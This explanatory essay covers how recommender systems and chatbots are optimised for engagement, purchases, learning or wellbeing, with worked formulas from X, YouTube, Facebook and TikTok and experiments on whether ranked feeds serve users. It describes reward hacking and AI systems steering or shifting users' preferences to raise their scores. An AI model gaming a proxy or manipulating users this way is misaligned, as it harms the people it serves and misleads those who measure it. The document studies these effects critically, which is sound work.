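# What AI systems trained for engagement, sales, learning and wellbeing show about optimising for influence

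## What does it mean to optimise a system for an effect on people?

Engineers at Meta trained a version of the company's chatbot with extra reward for replies that users were likely to mark with a heart emoji (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Real users then gave that version more hearts than they gave an otherwise identical version without the extra reward.

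Companies do the same with many other reactions. They pick an influence outcome, a measurable change in what people do, feel, know, want or believe, and adjust a system until the measurement rises. Social media feeds do this with viewing time, online shops with purchases, some tutoring programs with test answers, and some health apps with mood ratings. The effect can be welcome or small, so a pupil who learns fractions from a program counts as much as a shopper who buys shoes.

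The philosophers Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, gave the name "Automated Influence" to any use of AI that gathers and studies data about people, then uses the findings to aim messages or offers at them to change how they behave. They weigh three objections to it (privacy, exploitation and manipulation) and argue that each is stronger when directed at the social structure these systems create than at what one company does to one person. They conclude that the underlying problem is a crisis of legitimacy. Optimising for an influence outcome is narrower than Automated Influence because somebody must measure the effect and feed the measurement back into the system, but it is also wider because the target may be knowledge or mood as well as behaviour.

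### The optimisation loop

The procedure varies much less than the products do. It starts with choosing a reaction that software can record. For a chatbot, Han and colleagues list several candidates besides the heart: a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and correlated with longer-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes" and that the checking comes afterwards.

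The recorded reaction is usually a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what the company cares about, such as satisfaction or next year's revenue. The most common proxy is engagement, the recorded use of a product (clicks, watch time, replies, length of conversation). *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains that a goal like "keep users happy" doesn't help an algorithm decide what to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace a user's happiness back to a single decision. Engagement can be measured for each post. A slower proxy is retention, the share of users who come back after a set number of days.

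The product then logs each reaction and its circumstances, such as who watched which video, at what hour and for how many seconds. Engineers train a model on millions of these records to predict how a user would react to something they have not yet seen.

How a system acts on the prediction depends on the product. A recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, can score the items in a catalogue and put the highest-scoring ones first. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report on recommender systems from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a common design. The system predicts the probability of several reactions to each item, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

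A chatbot writes its replies afresh instead of choosing them from a catalogue, so engineers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would react to a reply. They then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The chatbot drafts several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot slightly towards the kind that scored well. Once the reward model exists, no user has to be present, because the reward comes from predicted hearts.

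For smaller choices, such as which of five reminder messages to send, a bandit algorithm is often sufficient. It chooses among the options repeatedly and learns from the results which works best in which situation. (The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, without knowing which pays best.) It has to divide its choices between the option with the best record and options it has little data on. Feeds involve the same trade-off, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay remarks in passing that showing people unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it may also lead them to develop an interest in it.

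A simple bandit optimises for the immediate result. Reinforcement learning can also credit an action for reward that arrives many steps later, which matters a lot for influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a recommender system cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could gradually move a user towards addiction.

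Companies then test the system on live users, since a model of past reactions may be wrong about new ones. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the difference between the versions. The company adopts the version that performs better, collects new logs from its users, and repeats the process.

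From the second round on, the logs contain the system's own effects. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site may display it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click and so helps the prediction come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review the mathematics of this feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Under some conditions, repeated retraining settles on a "performatively stable" model, which is the best possible fit to the data that its own deployment produces. They compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even though a better one may exist.

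### Four targets

A system can be optimised for any reaction that software can record. The four targets below differ in how long a company has to wait to measure them and in who benefits when they increase.

| Target | Usual proxy | How soon a company can measure it | Who benefits when it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, likes, watch time, replies; retention as a slower check | Seconds to minutes; days or weeks for retention | The platform and its advertisers; the user if the time was well spent |
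| Purchases | Clicks on a product, completed orders | Minutes to days; returns and regret come later | The seller and the platform; the buyer if the product suits |
| Learning | Right answers on the next exercise, test scores | Seconds for an answer; weeks or months for lasting knowledge | The learner if the knowledge lasts; the school and the software company through better results |
| Wellbeing | Mood ratings, questionnaires, the tone of a user's messages | Seconds for tone; weeks or months for a lasting change | The user if the rating is accurate; the app's maker if contented users keep paying |

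The commercial motive is clearest in the first row. Platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because they can sell the attention these measure to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A purchase seems a firmer sign of what somebody wants than a click, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's report counts purchases among stated preferences, but it also lists them as ambiguous because people buy on impulse. The report puts survey answers and long-term retention among the clear signals, but surveys take effort to fill in, and Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

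Some proxies for mood can be measured very quickly. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded its dialogue bots for, among other things, laughter in the user's messages and positive sentiment, which was estimated with a model that predicts which emojis fit a text. Both scores correlated with the votes that users gave by hand. These measures don't show whether anyone felt better the following week, which is what most people would care about in the learning and wellbeing rows. In all four rows, developers have a reason to prefer fast proxies, because a system that waits months for each measurement can make very few updates.

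### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about proxies comes from economics. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning is unusually exposed to this problem because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, training a deep learning model means making a measure the target.

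Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clicks were a tolerable sign of interest until the ranking gave uploaders a reason to attract them with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. When these spread across the site, the company responded by ranking videos by expected watch time instead.

How bad does it get? *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works with a very simple model:

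$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. For a video, $M$ could be the number of clicks, $G$ its worth to the viewer, and $\xi$ everything that draws clicks without adding worth, such as a lurid thumbnail. A system that optimises for clicks picks the video with the highest $M$. If $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, huge discrepancies are extremely rare and Goodhart's law appears only in a very weak form. If $\xi$ has a heavier tail, a few thumbnails draw enormous numbers of clicks regardless of the video's content. The top-ranked videos can then owe their position mostly to $\xi$, and the paper finds that maximising $M$ may harm $G$.

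That analysis does not cover cases where the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other, as they surely do in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this dependence. When both have light tails, the dependence does not change the nature of the effect, but the paper constructs an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation does occur. A good average correlation between a proxy and the goal is therefore only limited reassurance, because optimisation selects extreme cases, where a correlation computed on ordinary cases is least informative.

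The damage may also appear only when optimisation pressure is high. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracks the true reward $f(\lambda)$ that a system obtains when it is trained on a proxy, as the optimisation pressure $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. In the bad cases, the true reward rises at first, peaks at some $\lambda^*$ and then falls, and the paper measures the loss as $f(1) - f(\lambda^*)$. Stopping at the peak would avoid the fall, but finding the peak requires measuring the true reward, and people use a proxy because they lack that measurement. Engineers call the behaviour beyond the peak "reward hacking" when a system raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve its purpose.

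### Three ways to raise a score

Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a number and a goal, not what happened to the person while the number went up. There are three different possibilities: the system may have found something the person already wanted, changed what the person does without changing their wants or beliefs, or changed what the person wants or believes.

Suppose that a video app raises average viewing from 30 to 33 minutes a day. Several different changes could produce the same figure in the log. The app may have started showing woodworking videos to a user who likes woodworking. It may have started playing the next video before the user had decided whether to stop. Or a user who enjoyed long documentaries may have come, over several months, to prefer short clips, of which the app has an endless supply.

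Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a formula that separates the first possibility from the other two. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ its replacement. $D(\phi)$ is how people behave under the old model, $D(\theta)$ how they will behave under the new one, and risk is the model's average error. The error of the new model after launch is then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

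This is true by arithmetic, as the paper concedes, but it shows two ways to get a good score. A company can shrink the first term by predicting people better as they are, which the paper calls learning. It can also shrink the bracketed term by moving people towards behaviour the model predicts well, which the paper calls steering. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction applies to optimisation objectives in general, such as watch time or sales, not only to prediction error.

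Steering can mean changing what people do or changing what they think. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) distinguishes the two. A chatbot's answer can be accurate and balanced and still direct the user towards a commercially favoured next step, for example through the links it offers. The paper treats it as a different kind of intervention when a system repeatedly favours certain brands until the user's own sense of quality and value changes.

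People's own reports can be a poor guide to even the milder kind. In the *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) experiment, an AI assistant that adapted to participants changed their decisions, but their evaluations of the assistant barely changed. A company relying on satisfaction ratings to detect unwanted steering would therefore have seen very little. Participants whose assistant used their context did report feeling more influenced, but noticing the influence did not seem to help them resist it.

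An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system that serves that user, whether or not anyone intended it. Commercial recommender systems are optimised for behaviour such as clicking, buying or staying longer, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how behaviour and preference can then influence each other until the preference has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a case much like the documentary viewer's, in which a system that optimises for immediate enjoyment serves more fast, stimulating material, and the user's patience for anything longer may shrink. Both papers argue that such shifts could happen but don't measure how often they do.

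The usual metrics would not reveal whether a system had changed its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that engagement metrics assign no value, good or bad, to such a change, so a system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still appear to perform well if the user stayed engaged. An A/B test can establish that a new version increased engagement, but not whether it did so by changing preferences. A two-week test would also end before a taste that takes months to form could appear, which is one reason to run experiments for twelve months or more, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends.

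Telling the routes apart requires knowing what the person would have done, or wanted, without the system. Companies can estimate this for purchases by withholding an advert from some customers and comparing sales, and they call the difference uplift. There is no sales record for wants and beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* proposes measuring how far a person's preferences drift from the path they would have taken under some baseline system, perhaps one that intervenes as little as possible. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and either infer the preferences from later choices or ask people about them.

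## How does a feed learn to hold attention?

When someone opens a social media app, the software has to pick a few dozen posts out of millions almost instantly. To do this, it only needs to predict what that person will do with each post. The engineers who run the feed therefore don't have to work out what users would have wanted without it.

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually complete example. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 the company added working weights and filtering code to what it had already published about its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the code with the help of AI, explains in detail how the parts fit together. It is one person's reading, but its main weights match those a Business Insider reporter took from the same code.

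### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When a viewer requests a fresh feed, the system first selects candidates, cutting the stock of posts to a number that a ranking model can score one by one. On X, a component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the viewer follows. Another, called Phoenix, represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers and fetches posts whose numbers suggest a good match. The viewer's numbers reflect both a lasting profile and recent activity, so the pool of candidates should change when the viewer starts reacting to different posts. These and other sources supply a few thousand candidates. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) described the same two steps at YouTube, where one model gathered candidates and another ranked them.

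X's ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Most are probabilities, for instance that this viewer will like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at it. The post's score is the weighted sum of these predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities, but the weights are somebody's decision, and the ranking can depend heavily on them. Take two posts with invented probabilities, and a formula that counts only likes, worth 1 each, and comments:

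| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 15 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

For the same viewer, post B ranks higher than post A when a comment is worth 15, and lower when a comment is worth 5. A platform applies its weights to every post for every viewer, so an employee who edits the weight for comments changes what everyone sees.

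X adjusts the scores before it shows the posts. To stop a prolific author from filling the top of the feed, it multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and so on down to a floor of 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. The system can move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, which gives it some data on authors it would otherwise ignore. A further step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, to keep near-duplicates apart. The system keeps 50 posts and the app shows 35, which leaves a reserve in case a later visibility check removes some. Adverts can change the order again, because the default setting places them only beside posts that count as safe for brands.

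The last step before a company adopts a change to any of these parts is an A/B test. Reading the code is a poor substitute, because a change's effect also depends on how users and the system respond to each other. In 2023, for example, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the reach of those tweets could have grown by less than double or by more than fourfold.

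### Watch time at YouTube

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, but watch time is awkward to predict. Most people who see a thumbnail don't click on it, so watch time is zero for nearly every impression (one showing of one video to one person) and may be very long for the rest.

Covington and Adams handled this by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks. Logistic regression estimates the odds of an event, which are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In the modified version, each clicked impression counts as many times as the seconds the person then watched, while each unclicked impression counts once. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through why this gives an estimate of watch time. Suppose that $N$ people see a video, $k$ of them click,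 and person $i$ watches for $T_i$ seconds. The odds that the model learns are then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P}$$

where $E[T]$ is the average watch time per impression, counting the zeros, and $P = k/N$ is the share of people who click. When $P$ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are close to $E[T]$. With 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks that lead to 300 seconds of viewing each, the true average is 6 seconds and the odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1. The model's raw output $x$ is the logarithm of the odds, so the system computes $e^x$ when it serves recommendations.

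The same algebra implies that videos with higher click rates score slightly higher for the same average watch time per impression. If two videos both average 6 seconds per impression, the formula gives about 6.1 to one with a click rate of 2% and 7.5 to one with a click rate of 20%. In a feed where videos start automatically and most people watch at least a moment, the click rate $P$ is no longer small, so the approximation is no longer accurate.

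Other services have since tried to predict watch time directly. Tubi, a streaming company, replaced its weighted click model with Tweedie regression, which suits a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* reports that the change raised revenue by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, while a simpler measure of conversion fell slightly. Shaped is a vendor with an interest in the subject, but it is plausible that a model trained on a new target would do better on that target and slightly worse on the old one.

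### Points for comments at Facebook

The best-known case of a changed weight is Facebook's. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021 showed that engineers had scored these interactions with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the total according to the relationship between the two people interacting.

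A long comment is a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange between friends, but a much worse one under a political post, where people also write at length because they are furious. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change had unhealthy side effects on news and politics, and that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. YouTube's uploaders had responded to click-based ranking in much the same way.

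The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when scoring posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in stages, reaching zero by the end of 2020. It didn't have to retrain the model that predicted angry reactions, because a zero weight removed their influence on the score.

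### What TikTok and X reward

TikTok's formula has the same shape. An internal document that the New York Times described in December 2021 gives a simplified version, in which $P$ is a predicted probability, $E$ an expected amount and $V$ the value that TikTok assigns to it:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

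Two of the four terms concern playing the video, which only requires the user not to swipe it away. According to the document, TikTok wanted more daily users and tried to gain them by increasing retention and time spent.

Social Media Today lists the numerical weights that Truman Dickerson of Business Insider found in X's August 2026 code.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the post's link | 20 |
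| Replies, quotes the post or shares it by direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Blocks the author | −31 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43 |
| Mutes the author | −59 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will take an action. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect the score without a huge weight. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. A claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread because 234 is 468 times 0.5, wrongly applies the weights to counts of likes and reports. A stranger's report doesn't enter this sum directly, though it may affect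 later training or moderation.

The weights have changed since Twitter first published them. In the 2023 code, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a like had a weight of 0.5, as it does now, but a reply had 13.5. That made a reply worth 27 likes, compared with 10 now. The comparison is rough because the models that produce the probabilities have changed too. For original posts between two people who follow each other, the code now adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20. This bonus multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so it does little for a friend's post that seems unlikely to get one.

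In 2023 Narayanan noticed that Twitter's formula appeared to ignore implicit reactions, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling. He approved, because rewarding them favours trashy material that people stare at but would never choose to share. The 2026 code now rewards looking time, adding 0.004 for each predicted second. On the coefficients alone, ten seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, although the blog post cautions that their actual contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

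Even this disclosure has gaps. X published the structure of the feed on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to publish again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that how the system weighed content remained unclear. The August release added the weights but still leaves out the systems that use Grok, the company's chatbot model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says it keeps these systems private so that spammers can't work around them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The published weights may also go out of date quickly. Twitter kept its 2023 weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so often, and Narayanan found that the company had updated the file once soon after releasing it.

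### Credit for later viewing

A weighted sum scores an item by the immediate reactions it is likely to get. It doesn't count whether people then stop watching or go on to watch three more videos. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of YouTube's candidate generators to take this later viewing into account.

The recommendation model learns through a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. It summarises a user's history as a state $s$ and gives every video $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ of being recommended next. After each recommendation, the system adds up the reward over the following 4 to 10 hours. The reward reflects various user activities, and a video that the user doesn't click on gives zero reward. If the total $R$ is high, training makes the model more likely to recommend the same video in that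 state.

The difficulty is that the logs come mostly from older recommenders, which had their own habits. A video that they showed constantly collects a lot of reward just by being there. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of ten videos worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old recommender showed the worst ones most often. Without a correction, the new model favours the middle of the range: by their formula, it picks the fifth and sixth videos about 14% of the time each and the best one less than 5% of the time. Their remedy is to multiply each logged example by

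$$\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is an estimate of how often the older systems recommended that video in that state. Videos they rarely showed now count for more, and the simulated model learns to recommend the best one every time. The ratio can become enormous when $\beta$ is tiny, so the engineers capped it. Lifting the cap in a live test cost 0.52% of viewing time, which fits their concern that the model would otherwise learn too much from a few lucky recommendations.

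A second correction accounts for YouTube recommending a whole page of videos at once. Training for the single best choice would put all the probability on one video. Chen and colleagues added a multiplier, $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $K$ is roughly the number of places to fill. With $K = 16$, if the model picks a promising video only 0.1% of the time, the multiplier makes the training update that raises its probability almost sixteen times as strong. Once the video's probability reaches 30%, the multiplier has fallen below 0.1, so other good videos can gain probability too.

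The live effects on viewing were small and somewhat hard to interpret. Correcting for the older recommenders nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently nominated videos, but viewing time showed no significant change. The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". The page correction then raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, which they also interpreted as a better experience. Both interpretations could be right, but they treat opposite changes in the number of videos viewed as improvements, so the logs provide little test of whether users enjoyed themselves.

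*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that these were tests of single components. Each accepted change became the baseline for the next, so the percentages can't be added, and the model was only one of many sources supplying candidates to a separate ranker. A fraction of a percent is still a lot of viewing. YouTube said in 2017 that people watched a billion hours a day, so a 0.85% gain would be 8.5 million hours a day if it held for everyone.

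Chen and colleagues describe their aim as long-term satisfaction, though their reward covers less than half a day. Another group at Google stretched the horizon by building on the predictors that YouTube already had. For each video, their method learns an estimate of long-term value,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

in which $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the user's state afterwards, $a'$ the next recommendation and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that discounts the future. The estimate for one moment leans on the estimate for the next, so the system can learn from single steps without waiting to see how everything turns out. The engineers could keep their existing training and serving machinery and rank videos by $Q$ in place of the predicted click or watch time, and they tried this on live YouTube traffic as well.

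*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) trains candidate selection on the reward from a whole session. Chen and colleagues had corrected for how older systems chose the current recommendation but not the later ones, which made the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Matveev and colleagues extend the correction over several steps, which matters more when each recommendation gets credit for a longer period.

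### Training for return visits

Retention is a harder target than activity within a session because it is measured later and depends on a lot besides the feed. People stay away from an app because they are on holiday or have exams. Very active users come back almost regardless of what they see, so a model that credits the feed for every return will learn mostly from people the feed hardly affected.

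In 2023, engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, published a system trained directly to bring users back sooner. It learns to minimise the total time between a user's visits. Since a user's return is weak evidence about any particular video, the engineers added rewards based on faster signals from within the session. They also trained separate policies for more and less active users, so that habitual visitors would not dominate the training. In live tests the system raised both retention and the number of daily users, and Kuaishou launched it across the app.

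A target like this is one step removed from viewing time, and it may be healthier, since a feed that people resent could lose them. But people return to a habit they would like to break just as reliably as to an app they value, with equally short gaps between visits, so the target rewards both equally.

### Stated goals

Companies now describe their targets in broader terms than clicks. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued" only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so it trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos. The ranking takes these judgements into account, but for most viewers it uses a predicted rating instead of a stated one.

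Meta still presents time spent as a measure of success, at least to investors. In July 2025 Zuckerberg told them that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in one quarter. Seven years earlier he had presented a fall in time spent as acceptable if it meant better interactions.

Musk was blunter about X's algorithm when the company published its code in January 2026, writing that "we know this algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements", as heise online reports. The weights, published in August, reward posts for the reactions they are predicted to get and penalise them for predicted reactions that signal annoyance. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* concluded that the feed puts engagement above everything else, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

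## Do engagement-ranked feeds give people what they want, and do they change them?

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. On this view, someone who spends an hour on an app every evening values that hour more than anything else they could have done with it. In a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, argued that keeping a person online for another 10 or 20 minutes would be self-defeating if it made them less likely to return. He concluded that the company does best in the long run with a product that people value.

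People act as though they value Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100, although Facebook is free to use.

### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill it, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the chips away, and may keep eating them anyway. The host's guess would be safer with a bowl of salad. The platform in the paper aims only to make its users happy, so the problem comes entirely from treating what people do as evidence of what they want.

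The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Posts arrive one at a time. With probability $p$, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value $\bar v$ from each post until it has had enough, which happens after any given post with probability $1-q$. Each post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. On these assumptions, the average session length $L$ and the average net value $U$ to the reflective self are

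$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}\,W$$

The first term of $L$ counts the posts that the reflective self wanted to see, and the second counts the posts that the user kept scrolling through afterwards. Both make the session longer, but the second kind only costs time. Here are some invented cases with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$:

| | $p$ | $q$ | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Net value |
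|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some pull | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly stronger pull | 0.92 | 0.90 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| No pull, more interesting posts | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Between the first row and the third, engagement nearly doubles while the value to the user falls by nine tenths. In the fourth row, a visit would leave the user worse off. The reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, foresees this, so the user stops visiting. Use therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which is how Kleinberg and his co-authors explain why some people quit "cold turkey", often after being among the heaviest users.

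The sessions in the third and fifth rows would be logged as 19 and 20 posts, yet one is worth 1 and the other 20. An A/B test that counted posts could not tell them apart. Measuring retention is better, as Clegg's argument implies, because it would identify the user in the fourth row, but the third and fifth rows would still look equally good.

Some changes to a feed raise both engagement and value, while others raise one at the expense of the other, depending on the material available. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore do not conclude that everything tempting is bad for people. They treat people's reflective judgement as their actual preference, which is open to dispute, because someone who says they want documentaries but watches football every night may simply like football.

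Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure the strength of this impulsive pull in real users in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They let some participants set daily limits on their own future use of social media and similar apps. People happy with their habits would have no reason to set a limit that restricted them, yet the option cut use by about 16%. They also paid some participants to cut back for a few weeks, and these people continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that earlier use had increased later use. Fitting an economic model to the results, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model, but whether or not the model is right, the demand for limits is hard to reconcile with the idea that users wanted every minute they spent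 on these apps.

### Leaving Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* studied roughly 1,700 users who would accept $102 or less to stay off Facebook. It paid a random group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about an hour of their day. Those who left knew less about the news, and their reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. After the experiment, they used Facebook a little over a fifth less than the comparison group and asked for less money to leave it again.

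Allcott and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with a much larger group, about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, and published the results for mood in 2025. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, users who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than those who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04.

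So people wanted about $100 to give up something that, on average, put them in a very slightly worse mood. These findings are compatible, because Facebook is also where people hear about parties and keep up with cousins, and a person may sensibly accept a slightly worse mood in exchange. But the lower price people asked after a month away suggests that some of the original valuation was habit. It is also the closest these experiments come to measuring an induced preference shift, since using Facebook seems to have made people want it more.

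Deactivating an account removes the whole product, including messages from friends and invitations to events, so the effects of deactivation can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, isolated the effect of the ranking by asking people about individual tweets. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

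Participants preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. That preference looks small given that Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. But participants rated the political tweets chosen by the ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

The ranking picked angrier political tweets than the chronological timeline showed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the audit, 62% of the political tweets it picked expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Much of the anger was therefore already there, and the ranking amplified it. The ranking also raised the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents from 11% to 16%, and the share from the reader's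 own side from 48% to 50%, so it did not cut readers off from the other side.

A result from Milli and colleagues bears directly on Clegg's argument. They had predicted that ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, because a company that tests its feed for retention should avoid upsetting the people it wants back. Readers reported slightly more happiness (0.12 standard deviations), but also more anger (0.27), sadness and anxiety. Whatever effect retention testing had on Twitter's feed, it had not removed the tweets that made people angry.

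To test ranking by what people say they want, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's twenty or so tweets by the participant's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry than the engagement ranking and made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side kept roughly their old share. People who complain about a hostile feed may therefore partly want hostility aimed at the other side instead. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement.

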